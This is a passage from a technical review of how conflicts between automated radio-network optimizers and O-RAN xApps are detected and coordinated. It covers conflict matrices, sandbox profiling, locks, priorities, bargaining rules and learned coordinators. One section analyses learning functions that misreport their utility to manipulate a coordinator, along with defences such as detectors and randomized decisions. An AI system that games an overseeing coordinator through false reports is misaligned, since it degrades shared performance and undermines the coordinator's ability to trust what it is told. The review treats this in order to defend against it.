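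| Energy saving | Transmit power, carrier on or off | Cell load | Cell and neighbours | Few minutes |

One list has to cover all vendors. Räisänen and Tang describe a cell that fails at the border between two vendors' territories. A neighbouring cell on each side should expand its coverage to fill the gap, but each vendor's management system has data on only its own cells, so neither can calculate how far its cell should expand.

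### Mapping what each loop can disturb

Lateef, Imran and colleagues (2015), in *LTE-advanced self-organizing network conflicts and coordination algorithms*, look for conflicts in the trade-offs between indicators. If improving one indicator tends to worsen another, the functions responsible for them are likely to clash. According to Wadud and colleagues, Lateef's group classifies conflicts with a matrix that links functions to control parameters. It is called a coordination matrix, like the one in the control-theory papers, but it holds links instead of weights. Lateef and colleagues also warn that one conflict can set off another in a chain reaction.

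A simpler tool is the parameter group, a set of parameters, such as tilt and handover offset, that affect the same network behaviour. Engineers have to register these groups by hand, but they don't need to see a vendor's code to do it, because the groups depend on radio physics and not on the internals of any application.

In the matrix below for the four functions, a cross means that the parameter has a known effect on the indicator. The function responsible for each indicator is in brackets.

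| Control parameter | Functions that write it | Handover failures (handover optimization) | Cell load (load balancing) | Coverage (coverage optimization) | Energy use (energy saving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover offset | Load balancing, handover optimization | × | × | | |
| Hysteresis, time-to-trigger | Handover optimization | × | × | | |
| Transmit power | Coverage optimization, energy saving | × | × | × | × |
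| Antenna tilt | Coverage optimization | × | × | × | |
| Carrier on or off | Energy saving | × | × | × | × |

*xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024) gives two set operations for finding conflicts in such a table. The first compares the parameters that two functions write, and any overlap is a direct conflict. Load balancing and handover optimization both write the offset, and coverage optimization and energy saving both write transmit power. The second finds indirect conflicts by listing the parameters that affect a function's indicator but that the function doesn't write. Load balancing writes only the offset, but hysteresis, power, tilt and carriers also change cell load, so it is exposed to the other three functions. Handover optimization is exposed in the same way to coverage optimization and energy saving, and coverage optimization is exposed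 to energy saving.

Räisänen and Tang insist that conflicts have a direction, meaning that one function can disturb another without being disturbed by it. In the matrix, for example, coverage optimization disturbs load balancing through power and tilt, but the offset that load balancing adjusts has no effect on coverage. The matrix marks eight of the twelve ordered pairs of its four functions as conflicts.

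The other four appear when we also consider what each function reads. Energy saving acts when a cell is quiet, and both load balancing and handover optimization can send that cell more users. Coverage optimization uses the pattern of handover failures to find coverage holes, and the same two functions alter that pattern. All twelve pairs are therefore linked, so the map can't help an operator choose which to worry about. It shows which entries of the stability matrix *A* might be nonzero, but not their signs or sizes. The escalating and spiralling pairs in the previous section would have identical maps, although only the spiralling pair can settle.

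The map is also hard to maintain. Räisänen and Tang point out that changing one function's definition could, at worst, mean reassessing the whole matrix. They propose storing a few facts and one general rule instead. In their example, the facts are that tilt and power both relate to coverage, that a tilt function is running in cell 1, and that a power function is about to start in cells 2 and 3. The rule reports a potential conflict whenever two functions have outputs related to the same concept and work in adjacent areas. (The printed rule uses an input for the second function, evidently by mistake, since the example uses two outputs.) Adding a function then requires only a few new facts, which software can check for consistency.

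The rule assumes the worst case, that related outputs always conflict. Räisänen and Tang suggest refining it with ranges of parameter values. Open networks keep similar facts in lookup tables. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) describes a system with tables that link parameters to applications, parameters to indicators, and indicators to applications. It also keeps records of recent changes and violated targets.

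### Profiling each application alone

Never running two linked applications together would prevent many conflicts, but Brach del Prever and colleagues argue that it would also rule out useful combinations. An application that maximizes throughput and one that saves energy work against each other in a busy cell, but when demand is low, both can meet their goals with few resource blocks. An operator therefore needs to know how badly a pair conflicts, and under what conditions.

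Their framework, PACIFISTA, answers it with tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the network or an emulator:

1. The operator defines an operating condition, such as the number and movement of phones, their traffic, and the values of all parameters that the application doesn't control.
2. The application runs alone under this condition while the system logs its decisions and the resulting indicators.
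3. Software turns each log into a cumulative distribution *F*(*x*), the share of observations at or below *x*. These curves form the application's profile for that condition.
4. For any two applications, the software measures the distance between their curves and combines the distances into a severity score from 0 to 1.

Two distances do most of the work:

Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

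area distance = √( (1/*L*) ∫ |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)| d*x* )

*L* is the range of the observed values. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the curves. It reaches 1 as soon as the two sets of values stop overlapping, however far apart they are, so it is good for detecting a difference but poor for measuring its size. The area distance keeps growing as the curves move apart.

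The experiments used one base station, six phones and three slices, which are shares of the station's capacity set aside for different kinds of traffic. Every 250 milliseconds, each of five artificial applications, *a*₁ to *a*₅, drew a new random allocation of resource blocks around its own preferred values. The table compares *a*₁ with the others on the broadband slice. Severity is the average area distance for throughput and for the amount of data waiting in the buffer.

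| Compared with *a*₁ | Resource blocks, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Resource blocks, area | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₂ | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| *a*₃ | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| *a*₄ | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| *a*₅ | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Broadband throughput was 16.4% lower in the comparison with *a*₂ and 31.8% lower in the one with *a*₅. The paper describes these figures both as the effect of running two applications together and as the difference between them, so they are best treated as approximate. On the slice for urgent messages, *a*₂ allocated 51% more blocks than *a*₁, and the amount of waiting data fell by 84%. The same disagreement therefore hurt broadband users but helped those sending urgent messages.

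Joint runs also showed instability. When *a*₁ ran continuously and its partner changed every two minutes, the allocation swung more widely the further apart the two applications' preferences were. In another test, a throughput application running alone gave a median of about 4 Mbit/s, and an energy saver running alone used about 5 of the 50 blocks. When they ran together, throughput was about half what the throughput application gave alone, and they used more blocks than the energy saver did alone, so neither application achieved its goal.

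Three other applications had learned their policies by trial and error. They had the same goals but controlled different settings, and their conflicts were mild. The area distance between the throughput curves of the two that set slice sizes was 0.13, compared with 0.41 for *a*₁ and *a*₅.

To use the scores, the operator sets a tolerance and adds applications in order of priority, rejecting any whose severity with an already accepted application exceeds the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.25, *a*₁ can run only with *a*₂. At 0.5, it can also run with *a*₃ or *a*₄. The severity table has at least one error that would affect this selection. It gives 0.00 for *a*₄ and *a*₅, which would mean their curves are identical. They would then have the same severity with *a*₁, but the table gives different values.

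The bigger weakness is that severity measures how differently two applications behave, not how much they harm each other. In the example by Combes and colleagues, twelve base stations all ran the same power-control function, so their profiles would have been nearly identical and their severity close to zero, yet the stations were unstable together. A distribution also discards the order of events, which matters when each loop responds to what the other has just done.

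### Predicting the effect from how often each application acts

Severity isn't a forecast of performance, and it ignores speed. An application that acts every tenth of a second will mostly override one that acts every five seconds. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, add this to the existing profiles. When two applications write the same parameter, the latest command is the one in force, so each application should control the parameter for a share of the time that depends on how often it acts:

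*w*ᵢ = (1/*τ*ᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/*τ*ⱼ)

Here *τ*ᵢ is the time between application *i*'s commands. The predicted curve is the weighted average of the applications' separate curves, *F*(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*F*ᵢ(*x*), so making the prediction doesn't require running them together. If an energy saver acts every 2 seconds and a throughput application every 10, their weights are 5/6 and 1/6.

When two applications act at equal intervals but one always acts just after the other, the later one's setting is in force almost all the time. The paper corrects for this with the time each command stays in force, for example 800 and 200 milliseconds. But it calls these times effective periods, and using them as periods in the formula above would give the longer-lasting command the smaller weight. The weights should be 0.8 and 0.2.

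The team tested the method on an emulated station with three phones. The two applications raised or lowered the allocation three blocks at a time. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the predicted and measured curves. For comparison, the last row gives the distance between the two applications' curves when each ran alone.

| Energy saver / throughput application acts every | Resource blocks | Throughput | Waiting data |
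|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s / 1 s | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2 s / 10 s | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 10 s / 2 s | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Each alone, compared with the other | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Throughput predictions were good, with area distances of at most 0.03. For waiting data, the errors were 0.18 to 0.28. Any two weighted averages of the same pair of curves can differ by at most the distance between those curves, here 0.13, so the measured curve wasn't a weighted average of the two profiles, whatever the weights. The area distances for waiting data were small (0.01 to 0.03), so the large mismatch was confined to a narrow range. A plausible cause is that a buffer carries data over from earlier moments, while the formula treats each moment separately.

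The error of 0.45 has a different cause. The energy saver always leaves enough blocks to serve current requests and moves in small steps, so it seldom reached the low allocations in its own profile when the throughput application was also running. The paper acknowledges that accuracy may fall when applications respond strongly to each other. This is a serious limit, because such responses cause the instabilities described in the previous section. The method also covers only direct conflicts, and the test used only one pair of applications.

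### When sharing a parameter does no harm

Some direct conflicts need no treatment, because the agents' acceptable ranges (deadbands) overlap. *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* gives a test for this. If two agents watch the same indicator, with targets *r*₁ and *r*₂ and tolerances *δ*₁ and *δ*₂, their ranges overlap when

|*r*₁ − *r*₂| ≤ *δ*₁ + *δ*₂

The paper calls such agents compatible. For a larger group, testing every pair is enough, because if the whole group has no common range, the agent with the highest lower limit and the agent with the lowest upper limit will fail the test as a pair. Ten agents need 45 comparisons for each indicator they share.

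In the simulation, a throughput agent and an energy-saving agent both set the number of resource blocks in one cell. Each tolerated a deviation of 10 Mbit/s from its target throughput, so they were compatible if their targets were at most 20 Mbit/s apart. The paper measures harm as drift, the average distance of throughput outside an agent's range, as a percentage of the nearest limit. With gaps of up to 17 Mbit/s between the targets, drift stayed below 0.2%. Between 18 and 20, it rose to about 5.8%, although the agents still passed the compatibility test. The simulator allowed only six allocations, from 6 to 100 blocks, and none of them produced a throughput inside the narrow range that both agents accepted. Beyond 20, the energy saver took priority, and drift reached about 26% at a gap of 25.

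Demand can also make a shared range unreachable. In another run, both agents accepted anything from 37 to 52 Mbit/s, and each phone requested 1 Mbit/s. With 30 phones or fewer, no allocation could produce 37 Mbit/s. With 50 or more phones, arbitration was unnecessary and increased drift, from about 0.2% under free sharing to about 4% under a rule that always favored one agent.

The test takes little effort and is worth running, but passing it proves only that an acceptable state exists for each indicator separately. There may be no single allocation that meets every optimizer's ranges for both throughput and energy, even if different allocations meet each. The paper leaves coupled indicators, different sampling intervals and conflicts over separate parameters for later work. The test also requires vendors to disclose targets and tolerances, which a learned policy may not contain.

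### Detectors that learn the map from data

When nobody can write the map down, software can try to learn it as a graph, with applications, parameters and indicators as nodes and their effects as links. *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues, 2024) uses GraphSAGE, a neural network that computes a description of each node from its neighbours. According to Wadud and colleagues, the model learns only the links between parameters and indicators, from measurements over time. The links to applications come from the controller's records. Once the graph is complete, fixed rules identify the three types of conflict.

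The test data came from a mathematical model of conflicts, not a real network, so a good result shows only that the method can recover links written into the model's equations. In a working network, heavy evening traffic changes many parameters and indicators at once, and the method would have to distinguish links between them from correlations caused by the traffic.

Simulating a network doesn't solve the problem if a rule decides what counts as a conflict. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) simulates 13 base stations in Dublin with 117 phones for 540 seconds, while an energy saver and a handover optimizer adjust their settings. The radio conditions are fairly realistic, but the paper's own rule-based algorithm labels each moment as a conflict or not. A classifier trained on these labels is scored on how well it imitates the rule, so one with a perfect score would also repeat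 the rule's mistakes.

The usual score, F1, can be misleading even when the labels are correct. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that raise an alarm). If 95% of the examples are positive, a program that always raises the alarm gets an F1 of 0.97. Wadud and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of 22.6 million control messages, labelled for faults in their order. In most cases where faults were the majority, the detectors scored within 0.001 of a program that always reports a fault. They also criticize GRAPHICA, a graph-based detector tested on five synthetic datasets, for inconsistent labels and for not being compared with any other method.

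*ZODIAC* (Fang et al., 2026) searches for the network conditions under which a pair of applications will conflict, using only data from each application running alone. One model learns to predict the indicators, and a generative model then proposes plausible sequences of conditions that lead to conflict. Such a search tends to find conditions where the prediction is wrong, so the method penalizes conditions where the predictive model is uncertain. Without this penalty, many of the reported conflicts were spurious. However, the penalty also steers the search away from unfamiliar conditions, where an operator has most reason to look. The tests cover all three types of conflict in two simulators.

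### Why implicit conflicts escape

An implicit conflict arises, by definition, through a link that nobody recorded, so the matrix, the parameter groups and the rules can't detect it. The deadband test can't either, because it starts from agents that share a parameter.

Profiling has a better chance of revealing unexpected effects. If an energy saver lowers an indicator that no one connected with it, the sandbox log will show the drop, as long as somebody logs that indicator. The PACIFISTA prototype stores more than 30 indicators for each phone. But the sandbox also has to reproduce the mechanism behind the effect. An emulator with one base station can't show interference with a neighbour, nor can a test with six phones show what happens in a stadium. Some effects occur only when two or more applications act at once, so profiles of single applications miss them. PACIFISTA can profile a group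 as if it were one application, but profiling every group would mean returning to the 1,013 combinations.

Adamczyk and Kliks conclude that operators need protection while the network runs, because the dependencies between applications from different companies may be hard to determine beforehand. Their own detector finds implicit conflicts only after the damage is visible. Wadud and colleagues rate this type as the least well validated of the three.

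### Why profiles go out of date

A profile describes one version of an application under one set of conditions. If the application keeps learning after deployment, its distribution changes, and the manifest won't show this. Brach del Prever and colleagues treat a large number of outliers as the sign that a profile no longer fits and needs replacing. This works only if someone keeps comparing the live decisions with the profile.

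Adding a new application can make the profiles of existing ones out of date. Each profile assumes certain values for the parameters its application doesn't control. If the new application starts to change a parameter that used to be constant, the older profiles describe conditions that no longer occur. An operator who adds an eleventh application to ten existing ones may therefore need to do more than create one new profile and compare it with the other ten. In the worst case, the operator has to test every application again.

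A sandbox also becomes less accurate over time. Almohammedi and colleagues studied a digital twin that helps choose transmit power, and let it drift from the simulated live network by 10 dB. Choices based on the twin had a regret (the shortfall from the best possible choice) of 11.19. Regret was 0.55 when the system compared the twin's predictions with live results and stopped using the twin once the error grew too large. A profile from a sandbox that had drifted this far would be just as misleading, and a single test before deployment doesn't include a check against live results.

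### No common data to test on

Wadud and colleagues found no shared benchmark in the 106 papers they reviewed, either for any of the three types of conflict or for recovery after an intervention. Of the 71 papers on open networks, 41 used simulation, 19 a testbed or real controller software, and 5 recorded data. Each team picks its own simulator, scenarios and measures, so readers can't conclude that a method scoring 0.9 in one paper is better than a method scoring 0.8 in another.

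Real measurements exist. One group from Ericsson used records from about 800 cells to predict how a configuration change would affect indicators, based on what had happened in similar cells. But real measurements lack labels that identify conflicts. When throughput drops in a live network, the cause may be a conflict, a crowd or bad radio conditions, and the measurements can look the same. Researchers can create conflicts on purpose so that they know the cause, but then they usually have to work with a small network and artificial traffic.

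Wadud and colleagues propose a benchmark that starts with load balancing against handover optimization, continues with several applications and known causes, and ends with large mixed networks and real traffic. The first stage would require little more than repeating the 2011 experiment with open software and published data.

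## Choosing how to coordinate optimizers while they run

Tests before deployment miss some conflicts, and an operator may accept others because both functions are useful. A coordinator then has to settle them in the live network. It can make the functions take turns, rank them, compute a compromise, or learn from experience which decisions work. With any of these methods, no function may bypass the coordinator. In *RAN Cognitive Controller* (Banerjee, Mwanje and Carle, 2020), only the controller can change parameters, which is meant to keep the network stable.

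### One offset and two functions

Suppose load balancing and handover optimization share an offset *x* that can take any value from 0 to 10 dB. Each function has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well it meets its goal. For load balancing, the utility is *x*/10, because a higher offset moves more phones out of the crowded cell. For handover optimization, it is 1 − (*x*/10)², because a small offset does little harm but a large one breaks many connections. The curves are invented, but their shapes are plausible. Load balancing does best at 10 dB and handover optimization at 0 dB.

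| Rule | Offset *x* | Utility of load balancing | Utility of handover optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | 10 and 0 alternately | 0.50 on average | 0.50 on average |
| Priority to load balancing | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Priority to handover optimization | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest sum of utilities | 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Largest product of utilities | 5.77 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The sum *x*/10 + 1 − (*x*/10)² peaks at *x* = 5, and the product *x*/10 − (*x*/10)³ peaks at *x* = 10/√3, or about 5.77.

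Taking turns gives load balancing the same average as a steady offset of 5, but it reduces handover optimization's utility by a third. The harm to handover optimization grows faster than the offset, so the time spent at 10 adds more harm than the time spent at 0 removes. A learned coordinator could end up at any of these settings, depending on what its designers reward.

### Locks and schedules

The oldest method keeps conflicting actions apart in time. In *Coordination of autonomic function execution in Self-Organizing Networks* (Bandh, 2013), each function instance (one copy of a function, working on particular cells) sends a request to a coordinator before it acts. The coordinator checks whether the request overlaps with other instances in both impact area and impact time. If it does, the coordinator applies the operator's policies to decide what may run. Bandh's impact area is wider than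 Räisänen and Tang's because it also includes the cells a function reads data from and a safety margin.

Each function's developer also specifies its coordination logic, so one coordinator can handle functions from several vendors. Bandh tested a prototype on a commercial 4G network simulator running real SON algorithms, and concluded that multi-vendor automation is feasible if all the vendors follow the scheme. That is a big condition, because a single function that acts without the coordinator's approval makes the lock ineffective.

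The drawback of a lock is that functions have to wait. Suppose every change has an impact time of 15 minutes and affects a cell and its six neighbours. Those seven cells can then have at most four changes an hour, whichever functions make them. This limit matters little for antenna tilt, which seldom needs to change. But a load balancer that tries to act every second, like the one in the 2011 simulation, could make at most 4 of its 3,600 attempted changes an hour.

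A lock also does not settle the disagreement. 3GPP has proposed that functions request permission for each change and that the coordinator queue the requests. Moysen and Giupponi (2015), in *Self-coordination of parameter conflicts in D-SON architectures*, simulated such a queue with two functions that set transmit power. Coverage optimization raised the power to reach the edge of the cell, and interference coordination lowered it to protect neighbouring cells. The queue carried out both requests in turn, so power swung up and down, and average signal quality was worse than under Moysen and Giupponi's own coordinator. This is the "equal turns" row of the table in a more realistic setting.

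A scheduler goes further and decides which applications run at all. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) simulated four radio units and 16 users. One xApp set the power on each group of resource blocks, and another assigned the groups to users. Each had learned its policy over 100,000 short training episodes in which the other resource was split evenly. Running both together without coordination reduced the amount of data transmitted by 5% with slow users and light traffic, and by 16% with fast users and heavy traffic. For example, the power xApp sometimes put power on blocks that were not assigned to any user.

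The scheduler itself learned which xApps to activate, based on average user speed and traffic. The first version had only the two trained xApps to choose from, and when it deactivated one, that xApp's last setting stayed in force. This version performed better than running both xApps without coordination, but worse than running either one alone. The second version could also choose to split either resource evenly, and it performed best of all.

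The first result is odd because that scheduler could have reproduced the better result by activating a single xApp throughout, since each episode began with an even split. It evidently didn't learn that policy in training. Once it had activated both xApps, it couldn't restore the even split under which each had learned to work well. An operator who pauses a function should therefore also choose what replaces its last setting.

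### Fixed priority

With fixed priority, the operator ranks the functions. When a new command conflicts with one still in force, the coordinator rejects the command from the lower-ranked function. In Adamczyk and Kliks's version, the coordinator also blocks that function from changing the same target for a cooldown period.

They simulated load balancing and handover optimization for 200 seconds in a network with about 310 users.

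| | No coordination | Load balancing first | Handover optimization first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean user satisfaction (%) | 63.27 | 63.02 | 65.50 |
| Blocked calls | 547 | 508 | 542 |
| Link failures | 204 | 217 | 204 |
| Handovers | 5,630 | 5,701 | 5,415 |
| Ping-pong handovers | 3,371 | 3,476 | 3,273 |

In the table, link failures stayed the same under one ranking and rose by 6% under the other, although the abstract reports a significant drop. Ping-pongs fell by 3% when handover optimization came first, but total handovers fell by 4%, so about 60% of handovers were still ping-pongs. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs, and most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The ranking did have the expected effect, with fewer blocked calls when load balancing came first and fewer handovers when it came second.

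*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it used real equipment, with one base station and three Samsung phones connected over the air. Two xApps divided the resource blocks between a priority slice and an ordinary one, each recalculating the division every 10 seconds. One always split the blocks evenly, and the other averaged an even split with one proportional to the number of phones.

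With one phone on each slice, both formulas give 50% and there is no conflict. When a third phone joins the priority slice, the second formula gives that slice (2/3 + 1/2)/2, or about 58%. The xApps' results then differ by only eight percentage points, yet in one run without coordination a phone's download speed swung between about 10 and 24 Mbit/s.

The coordinator gave priority to the xApp that favored the priority slice. The standard deviation of phones' download speeds averaged 2.96 Mbit/s in ten runs without the coordinator and 0.65 Mbit/s in ten runs with it, a drop of 78%. The highest deviation in any run with the coordinator (1.51) was below the lowest in any run without it (2.18). Average speed rose from 14.2 to 15.1 Mbit/s, but it varied so much between runs that this gain may be due to chance.

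The experiment shows that always choosing the same winner helps, but not that this xApp was the right winner. Giving the even splitter priority would presumably have stopped the swings too. The losing xApp had no effect after the third phone joined, so the operator could have uninstalled it then without changing how the network behaved.

Fixed priority typically fails when two functions conflict all the time, because it then amounts to switching off the lower-ranked one. If conflicts are only occasional, the lower-ranked function is still useful between them. Fixed priority also ignores the size of gains and losses, so a trivial gain for the higher-ranked function outweighs a serious loss for the other. In the worked example, giving load balancing priority fixes the offset at 10, although moving to 9 would lose load balancing 0.1 and gain handover optimization 0.19.

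### A computed compromise

A coordinator that knows how much each function gains or loses at every setting can look for a compromise. *On the Necessity and Design of Coordination Mechanism for Cognitive Autonomous Networks* (Banerjee, Mwanje and Carle, 2020) treats a conflict between learning functions as a bargaining problem and uses the Nash bargaining solution. This rule multiplies each function's gain over what it would get without an agreement, and picks the setting with the largest product. Here the no-agreement value is zero, so the rule multiplies the utilities themselves. A setting that leaves one function with nothing has a product of zero, so the rule avoids it whenever another setting gives every function something. The choice also doesn't depend on the units of each utility, because doubling every value of one utility doubles the product at every setting and leaves the best setting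 unchanged.

The unweighted product of the utilities treats all functions as equally important. In his dissertation, *Coordination, Trust and Orchestration of Cognitive, Open, Multi-Vendor Network Automation Functions*, Banerjee (2023) adds the Eisenberg–Gale method from market economics and finds that it significantly improves overall network performance. In its standard form, this method maximizes a weighted sum of the logarithms of the utilities, which is equivalent to maximizing their weighted product. With weights of 0.7 for load balancing and 0.3 for handover optimization, the offset in the worked example moves from 5.77 to 7.34.

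The Eisenberg–Gale rule needs the logarithm. *QACM* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) prints the rule as a weighted sum without logarithms and uses it as a benchmark. In the worked example, with the same weights, that sum is largest at an offset of 10, which leaves handover optimization with nothing.

Their own method, QACM, starts from the minimum performance that each application needs. It works as follows:

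1. Each application in the conflict states the range of settings that suits it, and the coordinator combines the ranges.
2. For every candidate setting in the combined range, the coordinator collects each application's predicted utility.
3. It computes each application's shortfall, the distance by which its utility misses the minimum. An application that meets its minimum has a shortfall of zero.
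4. It weights the shortfalls by priority, adds them and multiplies the sum by 1,000. From this it subtracts the square of the number of applications that meet their minimum.
5. It chooses the setting with the lowest result.

Because of the factor of 1,000, the number of satisfied applications does little more than break ties. The calculation needs one prediction for each combination of setting and application, so 200 settings and four applications need 800 predictions.

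Wadud and colleagues tested QACM on artificial utility curves. In the first case, one application did best with a parameter at 18 and the other at 25. QACM set it to about 27, where both applications met their minimums, while the Nash product gave about 23, where only one did. With different weights, QACM set it to about 25, where both minimums were also met. If each curve falls steadily after its peak, both applications do better at 25 than at 27, which is above both preferred values. QACM doesn't distinguish between settings that meet every minimum, so it can choose one that lowers performance without benefiting any application.

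In a conflict among three applications, QACM satisfied two. Maximizing the Nash product gave a setting of −45, which satisfied only one. The comparison is probably unfair to the Nash product, which requires utilities that don't go below zero. The paper scales utilities so that the average is zero, which makes below-average results negative. Two negative utilities multiply to a positive number, so a setting that is bad for two applications and good for the third can have the largest product.

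The tests also show that resolving one conflict can cause another. The value of 27 pushed a fourth application below its minimum. When the coordinator ran again with equal weights, it kept the value at 27 and left the fourth application unsatisfied. With most of the weight on the fourth application, it set the value to 18, which satisfied the first and fourth applications but not the second.

A network simulation provides somewhat better evidence for QACM. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* simulates four base stations and 100 users in 500 runs of 10 minutes each. The energy saver requested a transmit power of 3 dBm (2 milliwatts), and handover optimization then requested 50 dBm (100 watts). QACM delivered 90 to 100% more data per joule than giving priority to either function. Compared with applying the latest command, it reduced link failures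 by about 17% and handovers by about 2.2%.

Giving the energy saver priority led to poor energy efficiency because efficiency is measured in bits per joule, and a very weak signal carries few bits. The energy saver had requested a setting that was poor for its own indicator, so part of QACM's advantage comes from correcting a bad request. It is harder to explain why resetting the power to its default of 30 dBm caused the most link failures, more than giving the energy saver priority, when the default is 500 times as powerful as the energy saver's setting. The paper doesn't discuss this result, which is a reason to treat the other figures with caution.

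Every computed compromise depends on the predictions. In the QACM study, neural networks explained 95 to 99% of the variation in utility, but the curves they predicted were smooth and generated from formulas. Cinemre and colleagues object that nobody can predict indicators reliably for every combination of active applications without an accurate digital twin. Bargaining also doesn't determine what the operator's priorities should be. *Direct-Conflict Resolution in Intent-Driven Autonomous Networks* (2024) applies bargaining solutions to conflicts between the operator's own targets, and the operator is responsible for setting the weights from the start.

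### When a function misreports its utility

The product rule uses numbers that the functions supply, and a false number can pay. Suppose load balancing reports a utility of zero for every offset below 5 and (*x* − 5)/5 above that. Handover optimization reports the truth. The coordinator now maximizes

((*x* − 5)/5) × (1 − (*x*/10)²)

The maximum is at *x* = 7.68. Load balancing's true utility rises from 0.58 to 0.77, and handover optimization's falls from 0.67 to 0.41. The product of the two true utilities falls by 18%.

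The false report works by moving the zero point. Exaggerating the scale wouldn't change the result, because the product rule doesn't depend on units. It would have a large effect under the sum rule. If load balancing doubled its reported utility, the largest sum would be at an offset of 10.

Load balancing gains even more if it exaggerates further and reports zero below 9, which raises the offset to 9.51. But if handover optimization responds by exaggerating too, and reports zero above 5, the product is zero everywhere and the coordinator has no basis for a decision.

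Banerjee points out that a vendor can make its product look superior by building a function that manipulates the coordinator. Manipulation can also arise without anyone planning it, because a function that learns may learn to send the reports that produce better results for its own indicator. *On Detection of Manipulative Cognitive Functions in Cognitive Autonomous Networks* (2021) warns that such a function can learn how the system operates and exploit it, and proposes a detector based on machine learning. In Banerjee's simulations, manipulation by one function degraded the whole network's performance. His example is a load balancer that proposes handover offsets in its own interest.

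His first remedy is a detector that uses regression to identify a manipulative function so the operator can shut it down. But the network may need the service the function provides. The second remedy, CoDeRa (Controller Decision Randomizer), leaves the function running and adds random noise to the controller's decisions. The noise makes it harder for the function to learn how its reports affect the outcome.

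In the worked example, noise can hide the effect of a false report in one trial but not over many. Suppose the coordinator adds a random amount between −3 and 3 dB to its chosen offset. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.73 dB, almost as large as the 1.91 dB that load balancing gains by the false report, so a function can learn little from one trial. But the average of 50 trials is accurate to about 0.25 dB, and a function can collect 50 trials in less than an hour if the coordinator decides once a minute.

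Even when everyone reports honestly, noise lowers the average utility of handover optimization by 0.03 in the example, because large offsets do disproportionate harm. Noise also does not protect against a vendor that already knows the rule. The vendor can calculate the best false report in advance, and the noisy offset will still average 7.68.

A more direct defence is to have a separate application predict each function's utility, which Wadud and colleagues mention as a possibility. If the operator or a neutral company ran it, vendors would no longer evaluate their own products. The operator would then need enough data to learn each function's utility at settings the network rarely uses, which are the settings where a false report is hardest to disprove.

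### A coordinator that learns

With reinforcement learning, the coordinator doesn't have to ask for utilities. It tries decisions, receives a numerical reward based on measured results, and gradually favors the decisions that bring more reward over time. *SON coordination for parameter conflict resolution* (2014) applies this to load balancing and handover optimization, with one instance of each in every cell. The two functions conflict over the handover offset, and the coordinator, called SONCO, treats them as black boxes. The numerical results show a trade-off between configurations, so the operator still has to say which side matters more.

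Learning a single solution for all functions together is difficult because the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of functions. If each function can raise a setting, lower it or leave it alone, two functions have 9 joint actions in each cell and seven have 2,187. Including neighbouring cells multiplies these numbers further. Moysen and Giupponi therefore consider this approach unworkable.

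They describe each function as a Markov decision process. This is a model with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Each function learns to solve its own small process. A coordinator steps in only when two functions choose different values for the same parameter:

- If one function's chosen action has the higher reward, the coordinator carries it out.
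- If the rewards are equal, the coordinator treats the conflict as a game and chooses at random, with probabilities from the game's equilibrium.

The simulation had six large cells with 38 users and 20 small indoor cells with one user each. Coverage optimization earned a reward of 1 when a user's signal was good enough to decode, and interference coordination earned 1 when the signal was at least as strong as the interference and noise. Both earned 0 otherwise. After training, each function running alone reached a state where every user had service. How long this took depended on how often phones sent reports.

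With both functions running, the coordinator did about as well as coverage optimization at the edge of the cell. Inside the cell, it left fewer users with a poor signal than coverage optimization alone, but more than interference coordination alone. Moysen and Giupponi call this a convenient compromise, which seems fair. They present the results mainly as graphs, so it is hard to say how large the benefit is.

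The random choice is less convincing. It comes from a game about two people who prefer different events but would rather go together than apart, and who can't communicate. If each gets 2 at their preferred event, 1 at the other, and 0 if they end up apart, then each averages only 2/3 at the random equilibrium, because they often miss each other. A coordinator that receives both requests could instead toss one fair coin for both functions, and each would average 1.5.

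Learning also gives weaker guarantees than the other methods. Some of these algorithms provably reach the best policy when there is only one learner, but the proof doesn't apply when there are several, because each learner's surroundings change as the others learn. Moysen and Giupponi argue that the algorithms still work well in practice. But the first scheduler of Cinemre and colleagues failed to find a simple policy that was better than its own. A learner also has to try bad decisions to recognize them, which is harmless in a simulator but causes lost calls in a live network.

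### One merged optimizer or several under a coordinator

When functions interfere with each other this much, using a single optimizer for all of them, or joint optimization, may seem simpler. Preciado Rojas (2022) argues in *Benefits and Limits of Machine Learning for the Implicit Coordination* that the links between functions are too complex to express as formulas, so machine learning should adjust all the settings together to improve one overall indicator.

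A merged optimizer can find the best combination of offset, hysteresis and power even if no single function would propose it. A coordinator that uses locks and priorities can only choose among the commands that functions send, and each function computes its command from a narrow view of the network. Merging also leaves no separate utilities for vendors to misreport.

Learning settings jointly takes more data than learning them separately. Four settings with 10 values each have 10,000 combinations, while studying them one at a time involves only 40 values. Preciado Rojas found that full joint learning of load balancing and handover optimization needed a large amount of training data. He then developed a hybrid that calculates some settings from known formulas and learns the rest, which requires less data. He applied it to load balancing with coverage optimization, and later to load balancing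 with interference coordination and energy saving.

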